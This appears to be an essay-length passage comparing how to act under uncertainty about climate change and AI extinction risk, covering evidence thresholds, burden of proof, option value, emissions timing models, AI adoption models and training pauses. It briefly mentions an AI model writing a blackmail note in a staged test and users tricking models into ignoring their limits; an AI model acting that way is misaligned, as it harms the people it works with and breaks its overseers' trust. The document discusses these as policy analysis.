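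The reply works against denial. Jerry Kaplan is sure that the fear of AI wiping out humanity is nonsense, but he needs positive evidence of safety to justify that, and thin evidence of danger doesn't provide it. The reply is much weaker against someone who says only that the danger is unproven. The lack of proof that aliens won't land is no reason to prepare for them. AI differs from the aliens because theory, experiments and expert opinion provide modest evidence of danger. That evidence is too weak to make doubt about AI extinction unreasonable, whereas doubt about human-caused warming had become unreasonable by 2001. But a skeptic who concludes from it that the risk of AI extinction is close to zero is claiming to know more than Charney's group did in 1979, with less evidence.

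## How much evidence is enough to justify acting?

Someone who doubts their house will ever burn down may still sensibly buy a smoke alarm. Similarly, someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still want governments to take precautions. How much evidence they need to justify a precaution depends on how burdensome it is and how bad it would be to go without it.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even in science, how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to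 be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction before they exploded it, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas uses research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, to show that scientists run this risk long before they announce a conclusion.

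In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats with dioxins for two years. Other pathologists later re-examined the rat liver slides twice, and the number of tumours changed each time. The last group, seven experts whom a contractor assembled for the paper industry in 1990, could not agree and settled the count by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. Calling every doubtful growth harmless may make dioxins look safer than they are and endanger public health, while calling every one cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. AI researchers face a similar choice when a model writes a blackmail note in a staged test and they have to decide whether to count it as hostile behaviour or as play-acting.

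Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists could avoid judging how much evidence is enough by reporting probabilities and leaving other people to act on them. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. The rat liver case supports Rudner, since officials who see only the tumour counts can't tell how the pathologists classified the doubtful cases.

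But Jeffrey also pointed out, more importantly for policy, that we can't judge how bad a mistake would be until we know what action we're considering. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. Whether this is enough evidence to use the whole batch depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that the batch is free of virus doesn't specify which.

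### The evidence threshold

A little algebra makes this exact. Let p be the chance of the harm and L the loss if it happens. A measure costs C and would prevent a share e of the loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − e)L, plus the cost C. The measure is therefore worth taking when

p × e × L > C

or, dividing both sides by eL, when p is higher than

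p* = C / (eL).

The evidence threshold for a measure, p*, is the probability of harm above which the measure is worth taking. For example, a measure that would prevent a tenth of a loss of 1,000 saves 100 if the harm occurs. If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking when the chance of harm is above 1%. If it costs 50, the chance must be above 50%, and if it costs more than 100, it isn't worth taking even if the harm is certain.

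A government that puts the chance at about 5% should take the first measure and reject the second, on the same evidence. "Too uncertain to act" and "too dangerous to ignore" are therefore both incomplete until the speaker says which action they mean.

American judges use a similar rule to decide whether someone was negligent. As *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, under Judge Learned Hand's formula, people are at fault if adequate precautions would have cost them less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The paper applies this to AI developers who, for example, never check whether users can trick a model into ignoring its limits. Hand's formula has no e, so it fits precautions that would have prevented all of the harm. Many climate and AI measures would prevent only part of the harm, and people disagree about how much.

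The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows that even a small risk can be enough to justify acting. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts that a NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The seals failed and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Waiting for warmer weather would have had little downside and removed most of the danger from the seals, so a 1-in-100 risk was enough to justify waiting, even without proof that the seals would fail.

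Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it, and he thinks people who dismiss AI extinction risk forget this. He is right about when a risk can be ignored, but his slogan, "big bang, low bar", covers only the size of the loss. A larger possible loss reduces the evidence needed to justify any measure that would help prevent it, but closing down an industry still requires far more evidence than inspecting it.

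A government can use the formula without knowing p precisely, because it needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose it knows only that p is between 0.1% and 10%. It should reject a measure with a threshold of 50% and adopt one with a threshold of 0.01%. It has to narrow the range only for a measure whose threshold falls within it, such as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can estimate extinction risk is therefore a serious objection to some policies but hardly matters for others.

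### Reporting rules, a carbon tax and a halt to AI training

A rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents costs little, but it may still not be worth having. If it costs 0.1 and prevents only a ten-thousandth (e) of a loss of 1,000 (L), it breaks even only if the harm is certain (p = 1). Its supporters therefore have to explain who would read the reports and what those readers would do in response. They have two good answers. First, the rule would also help with ordinary accidents, and each kind of harm it reduces adds its own p × e × L to the benefits. Second, most of its value probably comes from better decisions later, which the formula leaves out.

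Because warming has already begun, people arguing about a carbon tax mainly disagree about how much damage the warming will do, rather than whether it will do any, and about how much of that damage the tax would prevent and what the tax would cost. Uncertainty about the damage is usually a reason for a higher tax. Suppose damage rises with the square of the warming, a common simplification in economic models. Warming of 3°C then does 9 units of damage. If the warming is equally likely to be 1.5°C or 4.5°C, the two ends of Charney's range, the average is still 3°C, but the average damage is (2.25 + 20.25) / 2 = 11.25 units, a quarter more than if the warming were certain to be 3°C.

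When the EPA argued in 2026 that ending greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate, it was claiming that e is tiny. But a measure that deals with a small part of a problem usually has a small cost too. If a worldwide programme costs 50 and prevents half of a loss of 1,000, its threshold is 10%. A country that carries out a fiftieth of the programme pays 1 and prevents a hundredth of the loss, so its threshold is also 10%. The country may still be tempted to refuse because most of the benefit goes to foreigners, but that reason doesn't depend on scientific uncertainty.

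A government can also start with a low carbon tax and raise it later, but a halt to training the most advanced AI models is harder to adjust by degrees. Jeffrey draws a similar contrast between betting that the ice on a lake will hold and skating on it. Someone who proposes a bet can choose odds to match their confidence, but a skater can't adjust the consequences of falling in.

Suppose such a halt would cost the world $1 trillion. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, which is far less than American regulators assume, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. If the halt removed 1% of the risk, it would be worth its cost whenever the chance of extinction was above 1.25%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Under these invented assumptions about the halt's cost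 and benefit, the expert should support it and the superforecaster should oppose it.

But if the halt removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, perhaps because companies in other countries carried on, it wouldn't be worth $1 trillion even if extinction were otherwise certain. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk. If they're right, the halt couldn't be justified however likely extinction was. People who argue about a halt usually argue about how likely extinction is, but they may disagree even more about how much a halt would reduce the risk.

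### Inferring safety from ignorance

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted Pinker's comment, argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had any real idea what would follow. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thought that people who argue about AI at length talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to describe destruction than how a complicated society will hold together. He advised people to "take the plunge" with AI.

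Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to say we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. We would know almost nothing about what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander considered three arguments Cowen might have meant and rejected them all. The first is that major inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't. But someone could just as well compare AI to new human species, which Alexander says wiped out the less intelligent species before them. (His comparison is also doubtful, since some of those earlier species may have evolved into the later ones.) The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can get a smaller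 number by inventing more outcomes, and there is no reason to assume they are equally likely. The third is that we should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it could.

These replies work, but Alexander then makes his own mistake by saying that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Under that rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone immortal" and "AI will do neither" would each get 50%, which adds up to 150%. Complete ignorance doesn't justify any estimate, low or high. Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction needs the same kind of support that he demands from Cowen.

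Cowen's argument is much better if it is about e. He wrote that the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so preserving it isn't an option. He thought a delay might leave the world with a "more Chinese" version of the problem, and that AI could help with other dangers to humanity. These points imply that nobody can tell whether slowing AI down would make people safer, not that p is small. That is a good objection to a halt, but not to research on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend. Cowen supports that research and has funded some of it.

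Even on this reading, Cowen applies his agnosticism unevenly. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he is sure that countries won't cooperate to control it. If nobody can predict the effects of radical new technology, he can't predict that they will be good on balance.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The opposite mistake is to act on a tiny probability that no evidence supports. The threshold C/(eL) shrinks as the loss grows, so if someone claims a large enough loss, almost any probability will exceed the threshold. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can name a number of lives large enough to make up for it.

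Some arguments of this kind are good. Jeffrey finds one in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that we should look for knowledge even if we may never find any. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking, a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 makes the search worthwhile. The mugger's offer is different because he can raise the stakes without giving you any more reason to believe him.

One solution is to find the stranger less credible the more lives he promises to save. The philosopher Richard Chappell suggests treating astronomical stakes as a sign that the probability is correspondingly negligible. If you halve the probability each time the stranger doubles the number of lives, his offer never becomes more attractive. It also helps to ask whether equally weak arguments support the opposite action. Someone who wants to halt AI because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that it kills everyone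 also has to consider a similar chance that AI would have saved everyone from a plague. Since nothing supports either number, the calculation can't favour either side.

Whether worry about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on how likely a catastrophe is. People insure their homes against fires that have much less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and nobody considers that Pascal's mugging. Real evidence for a 1% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of action. But *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay on the blog From the New World, argues that many people settle on 1% only because they are reluctant to go lower. Very low probabilities are often correct. The chance that 20 coins all land on heads is less than one in a million, and with 40 coins less than one in a trillion.

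The essay is right that 1% isn't a natural minimum for a probability. But we can calculate the odds for coins because we know that each coin is fair and that they don't affect one another, and we have no comparable knowledge about AI. One reader, who puts the risk at a few percent, wondered in a comment whether they had good reasons for giving each route to disaster some probability, or just disliked saying zero. The same question applies to anyone who offers a low but alarming number.

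### Chappell's argument for caution

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to justify worrying about AI without using extreme numbers. He argues that people will build superintelligent AI sooner or later, and that there is at least a 1% chance they will do so within five years. He says we can't be confident that humanity would long survive it, and that even if AI improves slowly, people may gradually lose power to it. He thinks we shouldn't neglect credible near-term dangers like these, so he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but he leaves open what the precautions should be.

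His 1% is the chance of the technology arriving, so the chance of extinction must be lower. If superintelligent AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.1%. That is still eight million expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify research, but 0.1% is well below the 1.25% needed to justify the trillion-dollar halt.

Chappell explained in an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, why he wouldn't go much lower. He isn't sure how to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, so he divides his confidence among several methods, some of which give alarming answers. If you think there is a one-in-ten chance that the pessimists are right to put the risk at 10%, and that otherwise it is zero, your overall estimate is 1%. Chappell thinks society should spend something on such dangers unless it can put the risk below about one in a million. To get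 below that in this example, you would have to give the pessimists less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of being right. He also rejects spending nearly everything on these dangers, and admits that his estimates are basically made up.

One critic in the comments under Chappell's 2026 essay, an AI researcher who writes as fergusq, thought the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below 1%, because current methods lack essential abilities, such as working out what they need to learn and then learning it. Chappell replied that a decade of astonishing progress isn't a typical decade, and that he was claiming only a credible chance. Another commenter, David Mathers, started from a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% a decade. He divided that by five to be cautious and still found the resulting 0.5% a decade worth worrying about. Alexander had already pointed out in *MR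 Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that AI had advanced faster than most people expected since 2017, which makes it harder to be so sure that progress will stall.

Fergusq's other, stronger objection is that even if the chance were 1%, nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist, and plenty of people are already trying. If so, e is close to zero for extra spending, and Chappell's conclusion about research fails however large p and L are. The objection is probably too pessimistic, since researchers can at least study how today's models come to behave in ways nobody intended. But Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment, which leaves a gap in his argument for spending more on it.

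Vasco Grilo put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. He agreed that some investigation and precautions were warranted, but didn't think more were urgent. His position is consistent, since a risk of one in ten million comes to 800 expected deaths, and at $1 million a life, halving it would be worth up to $400 million. Grilo and Chappell can therefore accept the same formula and disagree only about the probability.

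Yarrow Bouchard thought that giving weight to other people's fears makes sense when those people are climate scientists, who form an expert community, but not when they are people who predict superintelligence. If ten years pass without superintelligence, someone who had given it a 2% chance could still claim to have been right. Bouchard also asked whether Chappell's reasoning would require assigning a 1% chance to Hinduism being true, since over a billion people believe it and the stakes are very high. Mathers replied that supernatural claims conflict with known science, whereas superintelligent AI doesn't, and that some of the world's most successful companies are spending heavily to build it. This is a good answer about whether the technology will arrive, but it does less to show that it would kill everyone. Chappell still needs independent reasons to take the pessimists' methods seriously.

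### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Fergusq said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof lies with the person making the claim. This may be a good rule for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't tell a government what to do while the evidence is uncertain. A company that releases a powerful AI model is also relying on a claim that the model is safe enough to release.

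People who would place the burden of proof on the regulator worry mainly about false alarms. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, argued that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* asks whether governments should halt progress because of risks that nobody can quantify accurately, and adds that estimates should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. The argument from humanity's survival so far is weak, since the same was true of every extinct species until it died out. Cowen's argument is stronger. Price notes that criminal courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. If a government could use a vague fear to shut down any industry it disliked,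 people would have good reason to demand similar protection.

But Price's example can also support the opposite conclusion. Courts protect defendants because of the harm a mistake would do them, while emergency rooms admit many people who turn out to be well because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is worse. Price thinks extinction is so much worse than needless caution that the heavier burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss the risk. This follows if the precautions demand little, but if they demand a great deal, a false alarm also does serious harm.

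Another reason to put the burden on whoever creates a risk is that they usually know most about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, which had declined to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. The argument is stronger for AI than for climate change. Oil companies did some climate research of their own, but anyone could measure carbon dioxide in the air, whereas outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model unless the company lets them.

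*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that no AI product should reach the market until people fully understand its possible harms, including any threat to human existence. No developer could meet that standard. Freudenburg found the same demand for certainty in environmental disputes, but here the company has to provide the proof. The paper also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty allows governments to restrict a technology but doesn't require them to. This reading is closer to what governments accepted in the Rio Declaration.

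The burden of proof can fall on different sides for different measures. It is reasonable to require companies to show what tests they have run and what they found, because they have the models and the tests cost them little compared with what they spend on training. A government that wants to stop training altogether should have to show that a halt would reduce the risk, because it is choosing the measure and other people will bear most of the losses. It can't fairly be expected to show this if companies keep the evidence to themselves, so a company that refuses to share its test results shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

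## When does waiting pay?

The formula for the evidence threshold applies to final decisions, in which a government either adopts a measure or rejects it for good. But a government that rejects a carbon tax this year can usually pass one next year, when it may know more about the damage. A measure can therefore be worth its cost today and still be worth putting off.

### Option value

Economists worked out the value of delaying a decision by considering whether to develop wild places. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) began by objecting that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. They asked what a government should do if it can't undo a development and will later learn more about what the place was worth. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

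Suppose a dam in a wild valley would produce electricity worth 65. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the untouched valley, but 20 and 100 are equally likely, for an average of 60. Building now is therefore better on average than never building. If the government waits a few years to learn the valley's value, it loses 5 in electricity, so the dam would be worth 60. It would then build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 20, and keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 100. Waiting is worth (60 + 100) / 2 = 80 on average, 15 more than building now.

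Option value is what the government gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more, and economists measure it in two ways. The OECD describes "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example this is 20, because a government that waited and learned nothing would end up with 60 whatever it did. The other measure comes from the study of business investment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) describes it as the net value of leaving the valley alone while learning. In the example this is only 15, because waiting forgoes 5 in electricity. Counting the 20 without subtracting the 5 overstates the benefit of waiting.

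If the government could remove the dam cheaply and restore the valley, it could build now and correct a mistake later, so waiting would gain it nothing. Waiting would also be pointless if people could learn the valley's value only by flooding it. Even when a step is permanent and more information is coming, caution isn't always right. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept a lower living standard in some years for a higher one in others.

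### Sunk money and lasting harm

With a dam, only building is irreversible. Climate policy is harder because acting and waiting are both partly irreversible. Greenhouse gases linger in the air, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But if warming turns out to be mild, companies can't recover the money they spent on equipment that only reduces emissions, which is a reason to wait. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analysed this tension. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less than it otherwise would, or to invest less in pollution control.

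The lasting harm is a weaker reason for early action than it first appears. Alistair and David Ulph (1997) treated emissions as irreversible, meaning that a later government can stop adding gases but can't remove any. This matters only if that government would want to remove some. If even bad news would lead it to cut emissions by only half, it can make up for some of the earlier emissions by cutting a little more. The earlier emissions still do damage in the meantime, but a government should count that damage whether or not it expects to learn anything.

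Kolstad estimated both effects in a numerical model of the climate and the economy, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996). He found no significant effect from the build-up of gases and a small one from money sunk in cutting emissions. That slightly favours caution about spending, but not doing nothing, and he suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Robert Pindyck, an economist known for his work on irreversible investment, also modelled both effects. In models like his, the best time to act depends on how much of a policy's cost is sunk and how slowly the pollution disappears. Calling something irreversible therefore doesn't settle when to act, since both opponents and supporters of a carbon tax can use the word accurately.

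### A worked example

Suppose a harm has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. Acting now costs 4 and prevents the entire loss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, so a government that had to make a final decision today should act.

Now let the government wait for evidence. If the harm isn't real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, evidence arrives in time with probability q, but by then a share d of the loss has become unavoidable. The government pays 4 to prevent the rest and suffers the unavoidable 100d. If the evidence doesn't arrive in time, it loses the full 100. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

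0.1 × [q(4 + 100d) + (1 − q)100]

The government should wait if this is less than 4.

| Chance that evidence arrives in time (q) | Share of the loss locked in (d) | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.4 | Act |
| 0.625 | 0 | 4.0 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.2 | Act |

If the evidence is certain to come in time and nothing gets worse meanwhile, waiting costs a tenth as much as acting now, because the government pays for the measure only in the one case in ten where it needs it. But if the evidence has only an even chance of coming in time, waiting costs more than acting now. If waiting locks in none of the loss, the two cost the same when that chance is 62.5%. If waiting locks in a fifth of the loss, the chance has to be at least 79% to justify waiting. If it locks in more than 36%, acting now costs less even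 when the evidence is certain to come in time.

The option to wait also raises the evidence threshold. If the government must decide once and for all, it should act whenever the chance of harm is above 4%. If it can wait, and q is 0.625 with nothing locked in, it should act now only when the chance is above 10%. An advocate of waiting can therefore accept that a 7% risk would justify the measure in a final decision and still reasonably want to postpone it.

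This argument gets weaker as the possible loss grows relative to the cost of the measure. If the loss is 10,000 and the measure costs 4, waiting pays only if q is above 0.996. Someone who advises delaying a cheap precaution against extinction therefore has to be almost certain that the evidence will come first. If the measure costs 400, the ratio of cost to loss is the same as in the original example, and the threshold for q is again 0.625.

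Whether to wait also depends on how much of the cost is sunk. Suppose the government can pay 2 now and 2 later, and that evidence is certain to arrive in between. It pays the second 2 only if the harm is real, so acting now has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2. If waiting would make a fifth of the loss unavoidable, waiting has an expected cost of 2.4, and the government should start now. If it had to commit the whole 4 at the start, it should wait. A measure that a government can abandon halfway therefore needs less evidence to justify it than one it must pay for in full.

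### The dispute over when to cut emissions

Economists and climate scientists had a dispute of this kind before the Kyoto talks. The UN climate convention commits governments to stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, but it doesn't specify that level. The IPCC had published illustrative emissions paths to several possible concentration ceilings without checking whether the economy could realistically follow them. *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, 1996) presented new paths that took the economy into account and reached the same ceilings. These paths allowed higher emissions at first and required steeper cuts later.

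*Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures* (Grübler and Messner, 1998) summarises the argument that the IPCC's paths required near-term cuts so drastic that companies might have to scrap power stations and other equipment before they wore out. An IPCC technical paper of 1997 gives further reasons why later cuts can be cheaper. Clean technology should improve. Economists give less weight to later costs, so at a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 spent in 40 years counts as about $14 today. The oceans and plants also have longer to absorb gases that people emit early. For a ceiling of 550 parts per million, the IPCC's path allowed emissions of 870 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100, and the path of Wigley and his colleagues allowed 990 billion.

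People often called these paths "delayed action", a label that the IPCC's *Characteristics of Stabilization Scenarios* considers misleading. The paths postponed the large cuts but assumed that governments would immediately start the work needed to make them possible. New power stations would still have to emit less than they otherwise would, governments would have to fund research, and everyone would adopt the measures that save money anyway. A politician who used the paper as a reason to do nothing was ignoring these early steps.

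The earlier studies had assumed that governments knew the ceiling from the start and that the energy system could be replaced in about 20 years. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) changed both assumptions in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*. Twenty years is a reasonable average for appliances, cars, power stations and refineries, which last between 10 and 40 years. But the three researchers pointed out that roads, buildings and cities last far longer, and that new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their potential. They therefore ran their model with replacement times of both 20 and 50 years.

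In the model, cutting emissions has one cost that depends on the size of the cut and another that rises with the square of how fast the cut grows. If a country has to make the same cut in 20 years instead of 40, it must move twice as fast. The second cost is then four times as high each year but lasts half as many years, so its total doubles before discounting. The longer it takes to replace the energy system, the more this cost matters.

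They then supposed that the right ceiling was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, and that governments would find out which in 2020. The table gives the cheapest cut in 2020 emissions, compared with no climate policy. The slow case combines a 50-year energy system with a 3% discount rate, and the fast case combines a 20-year system with a 5% rate.

| What governments know in 1997 | Slow case | Fast case |
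|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is 450 | 24% | 19% |
| The ceiling is 550 | 7% | 3% |
| The ceiling is 450, 550 or 650, and they will learn which in 2020 | 14% | 9% |

Governments that don't know which of the three possible ceilings applies should cut two or three times as much as governments that know it is 550, even though 550 is the average of the three. If they cut this much and the ceiling turns out to be 650, they have spent some money unnecessarily. If they cut little and it turns out to be 450, they have to transform the energy system in a rush, which costs much more. Putting off all cuts until 2020 raises the total cost of staying below 450 by 70% in the slow case and 32% in the fast one. For a known ceiling of 550, the same delay adds only 10% in the slow case and 2% in the fast one.

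In the slow case, if governments won't learn the ceiling until 2035, the best cut for 2020 rises from 14% to 21%. Learning later is therefore a reason to do more now, because a government that waits for the evidence has less time left to respond to it. In this model, the claim that the science will take decades to settle supports larger early cuts, although people who make it usually mean it as an argument for delay.

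The early cuts also depend on an assumption, which the IPCC's Working Group III identified in its 2001 review, that governments will meet the ceiling whatever it costs once they learn what it is. A real government that learned in 2020 that it should stay below 450 ppm might decide that this had become too expensive and accept more warming. The model also gives the strictest ceiling a one-in-three chance, and a smaller chance would justify smaller early cuts.

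The two papers contradict each other less than their reputations suggest. Hourcade (2010) himself accepted that governments are justified in delaying most of the cuts if they know the ceiling will be 550. Nobody in 1997 knew the right ceiling, so his group's assumption was closer to the decision governments faced. But his group measured its cuts against emissions that would otherwise have grown by about 2% a year, and even its cautious paths let emissions rise from roughly 7 billion tonnes of carbon in 1997 to about 10 billion in 2020. The models supported starting early and gradually, and neither side's results justified a sudden halt or doing nothing until the science was settled.

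### When to adopt AI

In the climate debate, waiting meant delaying a policy. Economists who apply the same reasoning to AI mostly ask whether to delay the technology, because they see its spread as the step that may be irreversible.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have switched can't go back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to stop pupils using chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. An industry should switch once its gain from the new technology outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Because the danger differs between industries, the safest should switch first.

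People in the model learn simply because time passes, as each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and assume that, if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the 20% falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. They also assume that half of the industries using AI couldn't switch back, and that a disaster would cost each of them between one and five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

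In the model, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving AI does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future output so large that a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. The result reverses when the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt it sooner.

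Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough. They warn that the numbers are hugely uncertain. They got their 20% by doubling the median from an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, and answers to such questions vary a lot with the wording. The steady fall from 20% is also doubtful, because if AI becomes dangerous only when it is much more capable, years without a disaster before then are weak evidence that it is safe.

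Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people learn about AI's harms whether or not anyone uses it. He calls learning without use "lab learning" and thinks it works well for medicines and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a trial and still change how a whole society behaves. In his model, the more widely people use AI in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

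Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but causes damage of 5 if AI is harmful, and the chance of that is 30%. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, so a government that couldn't learn anything should keep AI out. But a government that uses AI in the first period will know by the end of it whether AI is harmful. If it is, the government will stop using it. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case the government will gain another 1. The expected total is −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, so the government should adopt AI at once, even though it expects to lose at first.

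That conclusion depends on people being able to stop using AI. If AI adopted in the first period must stay in use in the second, then at a 30% chance of harm full adoption loses 1 on average, and the government should keep AI out altogether. If the chance of harm is only 22%, the government should allow a little under half of the adoption, see whether harm appears, and expand if it doesn't. Gans finds that learning through use speeds up adoption when people can reverse it. When they can't, learning through use makes optimists more cautious and can persuade pessimists to try AI on a limited scale.

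Gans's model fits harms that people can survive and study, such as misinformation or lost jobs, much better than it fits extinction. If the damage were a million times the benefit instead of five times, the government could accept a risk of about one in a million without learning and about two in a million with it. Even these figures overstate the benefit of learning through use, because after an extinction there is no second period in which to apply the lesson. Acemoglu and Lensman's model isn't about extinction either, since its economy carries on after the disaster. For extinction, they refer readers to the economist Charles Jones, who models AI that raises growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. In his model, whether to use AI at all depends mainly on how averse people are to risk and on whether ever greater wealth keeps making them better off. It doesn't cover the value of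 waiting, because nobody in it learns about the danger over time.

In all these models, the danger also comes from using AI. Slow adoption would do little against a danger that begins inside an AI company, so some people want to pause training instead.

### Can anyone undo a pause?

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Business and Finance, the signatories included Acemoglu, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no discernible pause followed.

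In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, simply waiting six months lowers a 20% risk only to 19.6%. The letter also called for companies and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The value of a pause therefore depends on what people do during it. Researchers can keep testing existing models, but they can't study the behaviour of more capable ones that nobody has trained.

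A pause is easier to undo than many policies because its costs build up month by month. Suppose a ten-year halt would cost $100 billion a year. If research shows after two years that there is no danger, governments can lift the halt having lost $200 billion instead of the full trillion. In this way, a pause resembles the measure in the worked example that the government could pay for in two parts. The losses up to that point are permanent, though, and can include the deaths of people who needed a medicine that the halt delayed.

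Lifting a pause may also be harder than restarting the computers. Officials who would take the blame for a disaster have little reason to declare the danger over, and rivals in other countries may have moved ahead. If chips and training methods keep improving during the pause, companies could make a larger jump when they resume than in any normal year, which would leave less time to notice problems. Having the pause expire unless governments renew it would help with officials' reluctance, but not with foreign rivals or the larger jump.

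Releasing a model can be much harder to undo. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it, at least until customers have built their work around it. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and the company can never get them back. Option value therefore supports waiting most strongly when the decision is whether to publish the weights of a model that nobody has tested thoroughly. Waiting then means holding back the technology, which is the opposite of what most people who call for more evidence about AI want.

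## Does waiting bring the evidence in time?

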